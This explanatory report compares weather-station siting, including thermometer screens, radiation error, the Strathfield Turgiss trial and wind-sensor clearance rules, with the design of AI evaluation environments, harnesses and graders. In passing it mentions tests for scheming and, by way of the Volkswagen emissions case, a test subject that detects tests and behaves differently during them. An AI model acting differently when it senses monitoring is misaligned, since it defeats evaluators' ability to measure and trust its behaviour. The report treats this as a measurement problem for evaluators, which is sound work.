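# Weather station siting as a model for AI evaluation environments

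## What a weather station and an AI evaluation are each meant to measure

Weather station siting means choosing where to put meteorological instruments so that their readings describe the weather of an area rather than the quirks of one spot. An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. In both cases the measurement depends partly on its surroundings, a problem meteorologists have been working on for far longer than AI researchers have.

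A thermometer that a laboratory has found accurate to a tenth of a degree can still give the wrong temperature for an area if it is badly placed. If it is fixed to a post beside a brick wall that faces the afternoon sun, the wall warms the air around it and radiates heat towards it. The thermometer might then read 24 °C while the air over the surrounding fields is at 22 °C.

Suppose testers give a statistical problem to an AI model that is good at programming, on a computer with a tight memory limit. The model starts by installing a standard set of data-analysis packages, as many human programmers would. The installation exceeds the limit, the machine shuts the session down before the model has written any of its solution, and the scoring software records a failure. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, describes this happening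 on a real test problem. The same approach works with more memory, but the recorded failure looks the same as one caused by lack of skill.

### Measurand, site and exposure

Specialists in measurement use the word measurand for the quantity a measurement is meant to determine. A reading can be judged good or bad only once the measurand is settled. The thermometer by the wall is two degrees out as a measure of the district's air temperature, but its reading is correct for a gardener who wants to know how warm the air gets around a fig tree growing against that wall.

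The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency that sets observing standards, defines representativeness as how well a reading at one point stands for the wider area or condition of interest. WMO's *Guide to Meteorological Instruments and Methods of Observation*, in its 2018 text, states that representativeness is "not a fixed quality of any observation". The area a station should represent depends on how its readings are used. Stations that feed regional weather maps should typically represent an area up to 100 km around them. For local uses the area may be 10 km across or less, and an airfield station should represent the airfield.

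A reading can differ from its measurand because of instrument error, siting or exposure. Instrument error comes from the device itself, as when a scale is slightly off or a sensor drifts with age. Siting is where the instrument stands in relation to buildings, paving, trees, water and slopes. Exposure is how open the instrument is to sun, wind and rain, and it includes the housing around the sensor. *The Weather Observer's Handbook* (2024) distinguishes site from exposure in this way, though meteorologists often use the words with overlapping meanings, and WMO sometimes uses "exposure" for both.

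*Vernier* (2026), a paper on a machine-learning model of local surface weather, uses data from airport stations and volunteers' home stations. Airport wind sensors stand in the open at the standard height of 10 metres, while many home stations are sheltered and record lower winds. When the home stations were left out of the wind training, the model produced winds 0.70 to 1.50 metres per second faster than those stations recorded. The home sensors may still be accurately measuring the wind that reaches a back garden.

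WMO's guide compares the errors that a thermometer and its surroundings introduce into a single air-temperature reading. The international and national standards behind the thermometer contribute a negligible amount. Comparing the thermometer with a reference in the laboratory leaves an uncertainty of about 0.1 °C if the staff do it well. Further error comes from the thermometer's drift in the field and any lag in the flow of heat between the sensor and the air. The difference between an effective and an ineffective shelter can reach 3 °C or more. Nearby buildings, unsuitable ground, hills or a shoreline may also introduce what the guide calls "large errors".

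WMO's *Siting Classifications for Surface Observing Stations on Land* estimates the uncertainty added at that last stage at up to 5 °C for the worst of its five grades of site, which is fifty times the laboratory figure. This is an upper estimate, drawn from published studies and some comparison tests, and most stations will do much better. Still, its size explains why WMO warns that site conditions can cause errors larger than the tolerance of the instrument. WMO also complains that people sometimes discuss error as though laboratory calibration alone determined it.

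### Scatter and bias

Errors also differ in whether repetition cures them. Random error changes unpredictably from one reading to the next, as gusts and passing clouds push the temperature up and down. Systematic error, or bias, stays the same or varies in a predictable way. A reading is then the sum of the true value, the bias and the scatter:

reading = true value + bias + scatter

Suppose that the air temperature of the district is 22.0 °C, that the wall adds a steady 2.0 °C, and that individual readings scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. For *n* independent readings, the usual 95% margin on the average is 1.96 × 1.5 / √*n*. An observer in the open field and an observer beside the wall would typically get these results, in °C:

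| Number of readings | Open field | Beside the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0 ± 2.9 | 24.0 ± 2.9 |
| 100 | 22.0 ± 0.3 | 24.0 ± 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 22.00 ± 0.03 | 24.00 ± 0.03 |

With one reading, the observer by the wall has a margin of error wide enough to include the true temperature. With a hundred, the margin has shrunk and the true temperature lies well outside it. With ten thousand, the estimate is very precise but still wrong, so the extra readings have made the observer more confident without making the estimate more accurate.

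Calibration can deal with the instrument's own bias, but according to WMO, observers can only reduce bias from the site. One reason is that the wall's effect varies. The wall heats the thermometer on sunny afternoons, may shade it in the morning, and at night gives off stored warmth that keeps it from cooling as the open field does. Subtracting 2.0 °C from every reading would therefore make some of them less accurate.

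A bias that stays the same over the years does not affect comparisons between years, so a station that always reads two degrees too high can still correctly measure one degree of climate warming. For this reason, WMO accepts data from unrepresentative stations for climate studies, provided that the record is consistent over time.

### Models, agents and their test environments

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. Earlier AI systems mostly did one job each. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that a modern language model can attempt any task that someone can put into words, so there is no obvious limit to what evaluators might test. The simplest test is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers, scored by the share that the model gets right. The computer that the model runs on has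 little effect on the score.

That changes once the model becomes an agent, meaning a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. It opens a file, runs a command, reads the output and chooses what to try next. The harness, which many researchers call a scaffold, is the software that connects the model to its tools and runs this loop. The test environment is everything the model encounters during the evaluation: the machine and its files, the tools, the network, the instructions and the scoring.

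Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a task a trial and the logic that scores it a grader. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but a good grader checks the airline's database for a reservation. Anthropic also points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together.

Building these environments is hard. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, because of infrastructure trouble. The missing 23 problems are 4.6% of the test, and a few percentage points often separate the leading models on such benchmarks. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, excludes agents because harness design and test machine configuration raise extra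 questions of method.

A weather station is meant to measure the temperature of its district, and an AI evaluation is meant to measure a model's ability. The tasks and the grader correspond to the thermometer, and the machine the evaluation runs on, with its limits, corresponds to the site. Whether the harness is part of what is being measured or part of the surroundings depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone choosing a finished coding product wants to know how the model and harness perform together, but the harness is part of the surroundings if the question is what the underlying model could do in someone else's harness. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) compares this choice to deciding whether to measure a fragile glass alone or together with its protective box.

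Both kinds of error occur in AI scores. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems, using three models and two harnesses. With the setup unchanged, a score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Averaging over more runs reduces this scatter.

Repeating a biased evaluation does not remove the bias. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, and running the original version a thousand times would have given a stable figure near 42%. A researcher then found faults that included a grader rejecting "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the faults and switched to a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%.

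A shared fault also undermines averaging, because the √*n* in the margin of error assumes independent readings, and Anthropic warns that trials which fail because of the same memory shortage are not independent. Comparing two models on the same machine may not remove the bias either. In the data-analysis example, some models did without the packages and wrote the mathematics from scratch with the programming language's basic tools, which needs far less memory. The tight limit therefore penalised the models that relied on the packages. This seems to me the least comfortable part of the analogy for AI evaluators, because a fixed setup is the remedy most people would try first.

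Representativeness also has a counterpart in AI evaluation. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance across the larger population of similar questions). Generalized accuracy has wider error margins because the test questions are only a sample. NIST found that two models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The distinction covers a change of questions, but not a change of machine or harness.

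### Capability and behaviour

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as repair a faulty program, while a behavioural evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice, for instance whether it admits a mistake that nobody has noticed.

Voudouris and colleagues treat capabilities and tendencies as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass, which is a fact about what would happen if something struck it. They write the quantity to be measured as *p*(*v* | *π*, *θ*), the probability of a behaviour *v* given features *π* of the situation and *θ* of the system. For a capability, the relevant situational features are the demands of the task, such as the number of digits in a sum. For a tendency, they are incentives, which might include a user's apparent motives or signs that someone is monitoring. Measuring either one means choosing the relevant features beforehand,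 varying them, and recording how the probability changes. A single score from one environment therefore covers only one setting of those features.

The same authors complain that evaluators rarely state what quantity they are measuring. They cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which nearly half aimed to measure something whose definition was contested or missing. Meteorologists know what temperature is, even when their thermometer is badly placed.

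### Earlier comparisons with physical measurement

Researchers have compared AI tests with scientific instruments for some years. Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019), in *Metrology for AI*, observed that AI researchers routinely compared two systems on a dataset without asking whether it was precise enough to detect the difference, although nobody reports a mass or a length without the precision of the instrument. Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, called for a discipline of "model metrology" whose tests would predict how a model performs in use. Ihle and Bynke, in *A benchmark is a sensor*, describe a benchmark as a sensor that can distinguish models only within a certain range of ability.

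The closest comparison to meteorology comes from Voudouris and colleagues, who imagine someone with no theory of heat testing a cup of tea. The tester dips in a piece of chocolate, a couple of hands and several glass tubes of unknown liquids, each with a single mark on it, and notes whether the chocolate melts, the hands flinch and the liquids pass their marks. Five of the eight indicators respond, so the tester reports the tea's temperature as 62.5%. This figure does rise with the heat of the tea, but it also depends on which indicators the tester happened to use. Voudouris and colleagues recommend patience as much as rigour, since early thermometer makers had a wrong theory of heat but still made progress because they stated their assumptions and could revise them.

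Physical measurement may not suit every part of AI evaluation. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that it fits hardware quantities such as computing power, but that tests for behaviour such as scheming may have more in common with psychological testing. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, uses the example of the Volkswagen scandal, in which the carmaker's software detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran during them. These works deal with the instrument, the scale, or a test subject that adapts to the test. The comparison between AI evaluation and weather station siting is this report's own, and searches found no published work that makes it.

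## Shielding thermometers from the sun

A thermometer shows the temperature of its own sensor, and in sunshine the sensor gets warmer than the air around it. Meteorologists call the difference radiation error. They have worked on it for about two centuries, mostly by shading the thermometer. Shade helps, but a shield also tends to block the wind, which would otherwise carry the excess heat away.

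### The heat balance of a sunlit thermometer

Picture a small sphere of radius *r* hanging in the sun. It intercepts sunlight over a disc of area π*r*². If the sunlight delivers *S* watts per square metre and the surface absorbs a fraction *a* of it, the sphere gains *aS*π*r*² watts. It loses heat to the air across its whole surface, which has four times the area of the disc. The loss is 4π*r*²*h*Δ*T* watts. Here Δ*T* is how much warmer the sphere is than the air, and *h*, the heat transfer coefficient, is the number of watts that pass from each square metre of surface to the air for each degree of difference. The sphere warms until the loss equals the gain:

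*aS*π*r*² = 4π*r*²*h*Δ*T*

Δ*T* = *aS* / 4*h*

Suppose the sensor is shiny or white and absorbs a fifth of the light (*a* = 0.2), and the sun is strong (*S* = 800 W/m²). With good airflow, *h* might be 50, and the thermometer reads 160/200 = 0.8 °C too high. If the wind drops until *h* is 20, the error rises to 160/80 = 2 °C. To get back to 0.8 °C without more wind, the observer would have to block 60% of the sunlight.

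The radius cancels out of the formula, but small sensors still do better because *h* is larger for them. Air flowing past any object forms a slower film around it, typically millimetres to centimetres thick in a gentle flow. If a sensor is much wider than this film, the air next to it soon warms to the sensor's temperature and then removes little more heat. A thin sensor loses more heat per square millimetre.

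de Podesta, Bell and Underwood (2018), in *Air temperature sensors*, worked through the balance for a cylinder, which is the shape of many electronic sensors, and tested it in tightly controlled rooms at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. (For a cylinder side-on to the sun, the 4 in the formula becomes π.) The error grew with the square root of the sensor's diameter, and theory has it falling with the square root of the air speed. A quarter of the diameter therefore halves the error, and so does four times the wind. Even under good laboratory conditions a sensor 6 mm across could be more than 0.1 °C out.

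Observers can also use the size effect to estimate the error. If a thermometer 1 mm thick sits beside one 4 mm thick, the thick one should have twice the error of the thin one. If the thin one reads 22.6 °C and the thick one 23.2 °C, the 0.6 °C difference equals the thin thermometer's error, so the air is at 22.0 °C. De Podesta and colleagues recommend a correction of this kind, and complain that many specialists in precise measurement seem unaware of an effect that other scientists described in the nineteenth century.

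The simple formula leaves out infrared radiation, which every object gives off and receives. By day, warm ground or the hot inner wall of a shield can add heat to the sensor. On a clear night, the sensor radiates more to the cold sky than it gets back, so it reads below the air temperature. According to the 2014 edition of WMO's guide, as quoted by de Podesta and colleagues, an ordinary unshielded thermometer can be wrong by up to 25 °C in the worst conditions. The guide's figures for a thermometer inside a screen are at most about 2.5 °C too warm in strong sun and calm air, and 0.5 °C too cold on a clear, calm night.

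A screen is a large improvement, but it restricts airflow, an effect that people underestimated for a long time. The usual design is the Stevenson screen, a white box with double-louvred sides. Burt (2022), in *Measurements of natural airflow within a Stevenson screen*, put a sensitive wind sensor inside one at the University of Reading for 101 days. The air inside moved at an average of 0.2 metres per second, about 10% of the wind speed outside at a height of 2 metres. The international standard for such screens assumes 1 metre per second, which the air inside reached for a total of 17 minutes.

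By the square-root rule, a tenfold cut in air speed roughly triples the error from each watt the sensor absorbs, so a screen that slows the air this much must block more than about two-thirds of the radiation to reduce the error. Most screens block far more than that in ordinary conditions, but they may not reduce the error over snow. *Albedo effect on radiative errors in air temperature measurements* compared sensors in naturally ventilated shields over snow with an instrument that sunlight does not affect. Half-hour averages differed by as much as 10 °C, and unshielded thermocouples (sensors made from a pair of joined wires) generally had smaller errors from the sun than the shielded sensors did. Errors without snow are smaller but still matter. In *Measurement Errors When Measuring Temperature in the Sun*, sensors on a south-facing wall in shields without fans read up to 2.8 °C too warm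 on cloudless summer days.

### The trial at Strathfield Turgiss

British observers of the 1860s had no agreed way to shelter a thermometer. Many used the Glaisher stand, an open frame on a post, which someone had to turn during the day to keep the instruments in the shade. George Martin, a physician on the Isle of Wight, hung thermometers under a thatched roof. Henry Lawson, an astronomer in Bath, designed a fixed box after noticing that friends' thermometers often differed from those at his own observatory by more than the weather could explain. In the mid-1860s Thomas Stevenson, a lighthouse engineer, published the louvred design now called the Stevenson screen.

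*Thermometer screens and the geographies of uniformity in nineteenth-century meteorology* (Naylor, 2018) describes how George Symons, who ran a national network of rainfall observers, tested the stands against each other. The Royal Society gave £45, a London instrument maker supplied the thermometers and Kew Observatory calibrated them. The stands went up in the grounds of the rectory at Strathfield Turgiss in Hampshire, where the Rev. Charles Griffith read the ordinary thermometers at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm every day from November 1868 to April 1870. Each morning he also read the maximum and minimum thermometers.

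There were nine designs, including one by Griffith, along with a thermometer hung in the open and another with air drawn past it. Many observers believed that trees and shrubs gave the truest shade, so one small stand was kept deep in the shrubbery for a time.

In November 1873 the Meteorological Society debated twelve conditions for a good thermometer stand, which Symons, Griffith and two colleagues had drawn up. The stand should keep off direct sun, reflected heat, rain and snow, and should stop the thermometers from losing heat to the open sky. Its own temperature should not affect them. Air should circulate freely, and nothing else should touch or support the stand. It should need no attention between readings, have room for spare instruments, cost little and be easy to move. Some of these conditions conflict, because walls that keep out reflected heat and block the thermometers' view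 of the sky also obstruct the air.

The Fellows spent much of their time discussing cost. Colonel Alexander Strange, in charge of scientific instruments for the Government of India, argued that it "should have nothing to do with the matter". Others replied that an expensive stand would exclude many of the volunteers on whom the network depended. The president suggested that the clause should mean as cheap as was consistent with efficiency, and the meeting agreed by ten votes to six.

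The Fellows also wanted every station to use the same pattern of screen, so that readings from different places could be compared. Robert Scott, the director of the Meteorological Office, warned that no single pattern could serve the whole British Empire. Meteorologists thought the Stevenson screen too small and too low for Canada and India, where it would clog with snow or overheat. The Fellows settled for uniformity among stations in England.

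Frederic Gaster of the Meteorological Office wrote up the trial. Thermometers on open stands recorded too wide a daily temperature range because sunlight reflected from the ground warmed them by day and they lost heat freely to the sky at night. They also got wet. Thermometers in louvred screens recorded too narrow a range. Compared with the Glaisher stand, the Stevenson screen missed the peak temperature on cloudy days and stayed too warm at night because little air moved through it. But in clear weather the air inside could overheat.

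Gaster thought too narrow a range was the lesser fault. The Stevenson screen and a design from Kew had the fewest defects, and the Stevenson was the "most handy and generally available". The choice was largely a formality by then, because the Meteorological Office and the Meteorological Society had been recommending the Stevenson screen since the mid-1870s, several years before Gaster's report came out. Naylor points out that they recommended it for lower-grade stations, where cost would have mattered a lot.

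The trial showed only how far each stand differed from a chosen standard, and "that standard is believed to be somewhat faulty". Gaster did not claim to have found the true air temperature. A side-by-side comparison can show that two arrangements disagree, but an observer needs an independent reason to trust one of them before saying which is closer to the truth. AI evaluators who run the same model in two harnesses and get different scores have much the same problem.

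A decade later the Society tried to improve the box. Edward Mawley, a meteorologist and rose grower, compared the old pattern with a larger one in a suburban garden near Croydon from June to November 1883. The larger screen let in slightly more light but also more air, and it stayed cooler in the hottest part of the day. The heat balance predicts this result when *h* rises by a bigger proportion than *S*.

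Gaster had hung an umbrella over one of two Stevenson screens and found that the thermometer in the unshaded one read higher. He told the meeting that the Society's policy had produced the same exposure everywhere, "but we did not get accuracy". The president, John Knox Laughton, replied that the best possible exposure was a separate question, and that until meteorologists agreed on it, all the screens should at least be the same size and pattern.

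Laughton's position was reasonable for a network of English gardens with similar sun and wind. A shared error cancels less well between a windy coast and a still valley, because a screen's error depends on the airflow through it.

### Wallis and colleagues on the older shelters

A long temperature record may begin with a thermometer on a north-facing wall and continue with one in a Stevenson screen, a louvred box, and the switch can look like a change in the climate. In *Quantifying exposure biases in early instrumental land surface air temperature observations*, Wallis, Osborn and colleagues (2024) gathered 54 sets of parallel measurements, including those from Strathfield Turgiss, in which observers had run a Stevenson screen next to an older arrangement.

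They sorted the older arrangements into four types. Open exposures are stands such as Glaisher's, and wall-mounted ones include thermometers on fences and windows. Intermediate exposures are sheds and thatched shelters with some side protection. The closed exposures were all Wild huts, freestanding shelters with a metal shield around the thermometer, whereas Gaster used "closed" for louvred screens. The table gives average differences over the year unless it names a season.

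| Older exposure | Series | Daily maximum, compared with a Stevenson screen | Daily minimum | Average temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 15 | 0.08 °C warmer in winter, 1.04 °C warmer in summer | 0.36 °C cooler | 0.21 °C warmer |
| Wall-mounted | 30 | 0 to 0.5 °C cooler | 0.44 °C warmer | 0.02 °C warmer |
| Intermediate | 4 | 0.21 °C warmer | 0.23 °C warmer | 0.22 °C warmer |
| Closed | 5 | 0.43 °C warmer | no consistent difference | 0.2 to 0.5 °C warmer in four series, 0.09 °C cooler in one |

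The seasonal pattern fits the physics fairly well. Open stands ran warmest in summer, when the sun is strongest, and the effect was larger in Spain and Australia (0.33 to 0.78 °C on the yearly average) than in Britain. For thermometers on walls, heat stored in the wall kept the minimum up. The gap in the maximum between the wall and the Stevenson screen peaked in spring and autumn, when the sun is fairly strong but low enough to warm the screen without reaching the wall. In winter the sun has little effect on either thermometer, and in summer it reaches both.

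Gaster's problem appears again in the spring and autumn peaks. A wall thermometer may read "cool" partly because the Stevenson screen it is compared with stands in the sun all year and heats up. Wallis and colleagues needed to join old records to new ones, so they measured the difference from the modern convention rather than from the true air temperature.

Although the yearly error averaged near zero across wall sites, individual sites ranged from 0.58 °C too warm to 0.26 °C too cool over the year, and single months were off by as much as 1 °C.

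Climatologists usually look for faults in a station's record by comparing it with those of its neighbours. This is a step in homogenisation, the statistical removal of jumps that do not come from the weather. Suppose station A averages 15.0 °C and station B, in the next town, averages 14.2 °C. If only A gets a Stevenson screen and its average falls by 0.3 °C, the difference between them drops from 0.8 to 0.5 °C and the software flags a jump. If both stations get the screen in the same few years, their averages become 14.7 and 13.9 °C. The difference is still 0.8 °C, so the comparison does not reveal the false cooling of 0.3 °C in both records.

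According to Wallis and colleagues, countries and networks changed over almost together, often without recording when. The seasonal pattern makes correction harder because the software often works on yearly figures. Sparse networks are hard to correct even when the changes are not simultaneous. *Insights from 20 years of temperature parallel measurements in Mauritius* (Awe, Mahony and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which researchers thinned out Switzerland's stations to the density of Peru's. The software could still improve individual records, but it could not reduce the error in the network's average trend.

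Wallis and colleagues instead searched old yearbooks and other documents to find which type of exposure each station had used and when it changed, then estimated the bias from the parallel measurements. For closed exposures, they estimated a bias of 0.043 °C plus 0.002 °C for each watt per square metre of sunlight reaching the ground. A thermometer would have read about 0.44 °C too warm in a month that averaged 200 W/m². For open stands, they used sunlight to estimate the seasonal pattern of the bias and local temperature to estimate its size.

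They found 2,519 stations in the middle latitudes with a probable bias and adjusted 1,960 of them. The adjustments cooled the northern mid-latitude average only slightly, by at most about 0.1 °C in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They were much larger in parts of Mediterranean Africa and central Asia, where they reached 0.57 °C for the year and 0.79 °C in summer. HadCRUT5, a major global temperature record, had allowed for the problem with a fixed margin of uncertainty that ignored the season and how each country had shielded its thermometers.

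The estimates are much better for open stands than for walls. Wallis and colleagues scored them on a scale where 1 means that the adjustment removes the whole bias and 0 means that it does no better than leaving the record alone. The middle half of the scores ran from 0.39 to 0.96 for open stands, but only from 0.09 to 0.44 for walls, which differ too much from one building to another. They did not adjust intermediate exposures. They had only a few series to work from, and the seasonal pattern in their model depended on just one, Griffith's readings at Strathfield Turgiss.

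Parallel measurements from outside the middle latitudes are even scarcer, which makes the Mauritius record valuable. Between 1884 and 1903 the island's observatory ran up to six thermometer arrangements within 80 metres of each other, including a well-ventilated room, a shaded recorder and several screens. Awe and colleagues found differences between the arrangements of tenths of a degree to more than 1 °C, largest for the daily maximum and minimum. The observatory's staff had regularly checked every thermometer against the same standard instrument from Kew, so nearly all of the disagreement must have come from the housing, the placement and how the readings were taken.

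### Stevenson screens and fans

A fan-ventilated, or aspirated, thermometer does not depend on the wind, because an electric fan draws outside air over its shielded sensor at a steady speed, typically several metres per second. For *Accuracy of daily extreme air temperatures under natural variations*, Harrison and Burt (2024) ran one beside a large Stevenson screen at Reading from November 2019 to February 2023. The two had identical sensors, sampled every second.

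The Victorian design did well. Over about 1.7 million one-minute averages, the median difference was 0.01 °C, and half of the differences were between 0.05 °C too cold and 0.12 °C too warm. Over 1,210 days, the screen read a median of 0.02 °C too cold at the daily minimum and 0.06 °C too cold at the daily maximum. Errors of more than 1 °C occurred in about 1% of cases.

Some of those rare errors came on calm, clear nights, when the screen radiated heat to the sky and the minimum came out too low. In others, the maximum came out too high, mostly on still days between November and February, when the sun was low. The worst overheating happened in winter because summer afternoons at Reading are usually breezy. *Quantifying uncertainties in climate data* (Harrison and Burt, 2021) shows in detail how, on a clear Christmas Day in 2019, the wind dropped in the afternoon and the screen read more than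 1 °C too warm around the time of the day's maximum.

The sensor's slowness cannot explain these errors. A slow thermometer misses the bottom of a dip and the top of a peak, so it would record a minimum that was too high and a maximum that was too low, the opposite of what happened. The winter error also grew with the amount of direct sunlight over the previous hour, as it should if the sun was heating the box.

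Harrison and Burt looked at wind records from 2,337 sites in and around Europe to see how common such weather is. The air was too still for good ventilation in about 12% of readings at 6 am, near the usual time of the minimum temperature, and in 4% at 3 pm, near the maximum. These figures include all readings taken in risky conditions, many of which will have been accurate. The 1% at Reading is a better guide to how often serious errors occur, though it comes from one site in southern England.

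Slow sensors cause errors of their own. WMO advises that a sensor should register 63% of a sudden temperature change within 20 seconds. In *Fundamental sensor response time limitations of practical air temperature measurement*, Harrison and Burt (2025) tested sensors of three thicknesses in the same Stevenson screen and found that they can take 20 minutes or more in calm air. Only the thinnest, at 2 mm, met the WMO advice, and only in winds of at least 3 metres per second.

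On one light-wind afternoon in June 2024, the 2 mm sensor recorded a maximum of 23.0 °C, the 4 mm sensor 22.2 °C, and the fan-ventilated thermometer outside 22.7 °C. Over 899 days, the 4 mm sensor understated the typical daily range by 0.2 °C. It recorded 12 days above 30 °C and the 2 mm sensor recorded 16, so a count of hot days from a single station would depend on the thickness of the probe.

The fan-ventilated reference has faults too. Its maker allows for a radiation error of up to 0.2 °C in full sun, and its sensor took about 42 seconds to respond, which is also outside WMO's advice. Still, these faults have known limits, whereas Gaster could not put limits on the faults of the standard at Strathfield Turgiss.

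Harrison and Burt say none of this casts doubt on global warming, because averaging over very many sites greatly reduces errors peculiar to each one. The faults matter more for a single station's records and for counts of days above a threshold. The WMO increasingly recommends fans. All 114 stations of the US Climate Reference Network have them, but as of 2024 the UK Met Office's operational network had none.

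A sudden switch from the old screens to the new thermometers would repeat the mistake of the nineteenth century and put a new jump into every record at about the same time. Harrison and Burt, like WMO, recommend running the old screen and the new thermometer together for one or two years. If a whole country switches at once, that overlap may be the only direct evidence of how much the new equipment changed the readings.

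## Keeping wind sensors clear of obstacles

An anemometer, or wind-speed sensor, is usually accurate enough for weather reporting. WMO's *Measurement of Meteorological Variables* puts the achievable uncertainty at 0.5 metres per second (m/s) in winds up to 5 m/s, and at 10% in stronger winds. Finding a good place for the sensor is much harder, because a row of trees 100 metres away can slow the wind that reaches it. According to WMO's *Measurement of Surface Wind*, readings without exposure problems "hardly exist".

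### How obstacles and rough ground slow the wind

When wind meets a wall, some of the air rises over the top and some goes round the ends. Behind the wall is a wake of slower, swirling air. Close to the wall the air can flow backwards, so a wind vane there may point the wrong way. Further downwind, faster air from above mixes into the wake and the average speed recovers. Obstacles reduce gusts less than average wind speed, so a sheltered station may record a low average with gusts nearly as strong as those in the open.

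WMO warns that the wake behind an obstacle easily extends to 12 or 15 times the obstacle's height, and weaker effects reach further. *The fence experiment* (Peña, 2016) cites a test in which a porous plastic fence affected the wind at every measuring position out to 20 fence heights. WMO's *Siting Classification*, a set of answers to questions from weather services, states that instruments can detect the effect of a 10-metre building 300 metres away, or 30 times its height.

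The ground slows the wind too, and rough ground slows it more. When the sun is not heating the ground strongly and the ground is not cooling fast, the average wind speed *U* at height *z* follows the logarithmic wind profile:

*U*(*z*) = (*u*\* / *κ*) ln(*z* / *z*₀)

Here *u*\* (the friction velocity) measures how hard the wind drags on the ground, and *κ* is a constant of about 0.4. The roughness length *z*₀ describes how rough the surface is. *Standard Practice for Characterizing Surface Wind* defines it as the height at which the wind speed would fall to zero if the profile continued downwards. It is much smaller than the objects that make the surface rough. WMO's table gives 0.0002 m for open sea, 0.03 m for flat grassland, 0.25 m for high crops with scattered obstacles, 1 m for suburbs or forest, and 2 m or more for city centres.

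Wind speed rises with the logarithm of height, so it changes fastest near the ground. Over grassland, the speed at 2 metres is ln(2/0.03) / ln(10/0.03), or 72%, of the speed at 10 metres. Over high crops it is 56%. Two perfect anemometers could therefore give different readings in the same weather because one stood on a shorter mast or in a rougher field.

WMO defines a reference wind as the wind 10 metres above ground over terrain with a roughness length of 0.03 m. The quantity being measured is then the same at every station, even one surrounded by maize.

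### Clearance distances

The traditional rule is to put the sensor 10 metres up, at least ten times as far from any obstacle as the obstacle is tall. WMO calls this distance "an absolute minimum", since wakes often reach further. It uses five siting classes to grade how well a site meets such rules. Leroy (2025) explains in *Representativeness of observations* that these classes grew out of French practice.

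| Class | Minimum distance from obstacles | Distance from trees 8 m tall | Uncertainty added by the site | Correction for obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 × height | 240 m | none stated | unnecessary |
| 2 | 10 × height | 80 m | up to 30% | sometimes possible |
| 3 | 5 × height | 40 m | up to 50% | no |
| 4 | 2.5 × height | 20 m | more than 50% | no |

Class 5 covers everything worse, and WMO does not attempt to put a figure on its uncertainty.

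In a wind of 8 m/s, the sensor itself might be wrong by 0.8 m/s. A class 2 site could add an error of up to 2.4 m/s, and a class 3 site up to 4 m/s. WMO intends the percentages behind these figures as orders of magnitude and does not expect every reading to be that far out. For instance, trees to the west of a mast do little harm when the wind is from the east, so the error in a yearly average depends on how often the wind blows from the west.

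Under the rules, an object is an obstacle if it fills more than 10° of the view from the sensor. A row of trees 80 metres away is an obstacle if it is longer than about 14 metres, and one 240 metres away if it is longer than about 42 metres. In classes 1 and 2, observers can ignore single obstacles lower than 4 metres.

Thin objects more than 8 metres tall, such as lamp posts, have their own rule because the airflow recovers quickly behind them. In classes 1 and 2, the sensor must be at least 15 times the object's width away, which is only 4.5 metres for a post 30 centimetres thick. WMO adds that a cluster of thin objects may have to count as one wide obstacle. The ground's roughness length must also be no more than 0.1 m for class 1 and 0.25 m for class 2.

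Tree growth can also lower a station's class. A mast 80 metres from an 8-metre tree line just qualifies for class 2, but once the trees reach 9 metres, the limit is 90 metres and the station drops to class 3. This is why WMO wants each station to keep a map of its surroundings out to 2 kilometres and to record new buildings and growing trees in its logbook.

WMO accepts that very few stations will reach class 1 for wind, and it acknowledges in its urban guidance that most built-up sites cannot meet the standard rules.

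### Raising the mast

Where there are many obstacles taller than 2 metres, WMO recommends putting the sensor 10 metres above their average height. The observer then measures each obstacle from a level 10 metres below the sensor instead of from the ground. With the sensor at 13 metres, that level is 3 metres above the ground, so a 7-metre obstacle counts as 4 metres tall. The distance required for class 1 falls from 210 to 120 metres. For the 8-metre tree line, the same mast would reduce it from 240 to 150 metres.

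WMO describes a taller mast as a permanent but partial solution. Taller masts cost more, and they work badly if obstacles shelter the sensor much more from some directions than from others. A sensor raised above a uniform orchard is clear of the treetops in any wind direction, but one beside a single tall building may still be in the building's wake when the wind comes from that side.

Roofs and towers themselves disturb the wind. The WMO advises raising a rooftop sensor at least one building width above the roof, so a building 20 metres wide would need a mast at least 20 metres tall. A sensor on the side of a tower should be mounted on an arm at least three tower widths long.

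### Correcting for rough ground

Suppose an anemometer 10 metres above high crops reads 5.0 m/s. The roughness length there is 0.25 m, so the reading is lower than the reference wind. WMO's wind chapter gives a correction based on the idea that, high enough up, the wind is much the same whatever the local ground is like. The observer uses the logarithmic profile to work up to 60 metres over the crops, then back down to 10 metres over grassland:

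Wind at 60 m = 5.0 × ln(60/0.25) / ln(10/0.25) = 5.0 × 5.48 / 3.69 = 7.4 m/s

Reference wind = 7.4 × ln(10/0.03) / ln(60/0.03) = 7.4 × 5.81 / 7.60 = 5.7 m/s

For a sensor at height *z* over ground of roughness *z*₀ᵤ, the two steps combine into one formula:

*U*corrected = *U* × [ln(60/*z*₀ᵤ) × ln(10/0.03)] / [ln(*z*/*z*₀ᵤ) × ln(60/0.03)]

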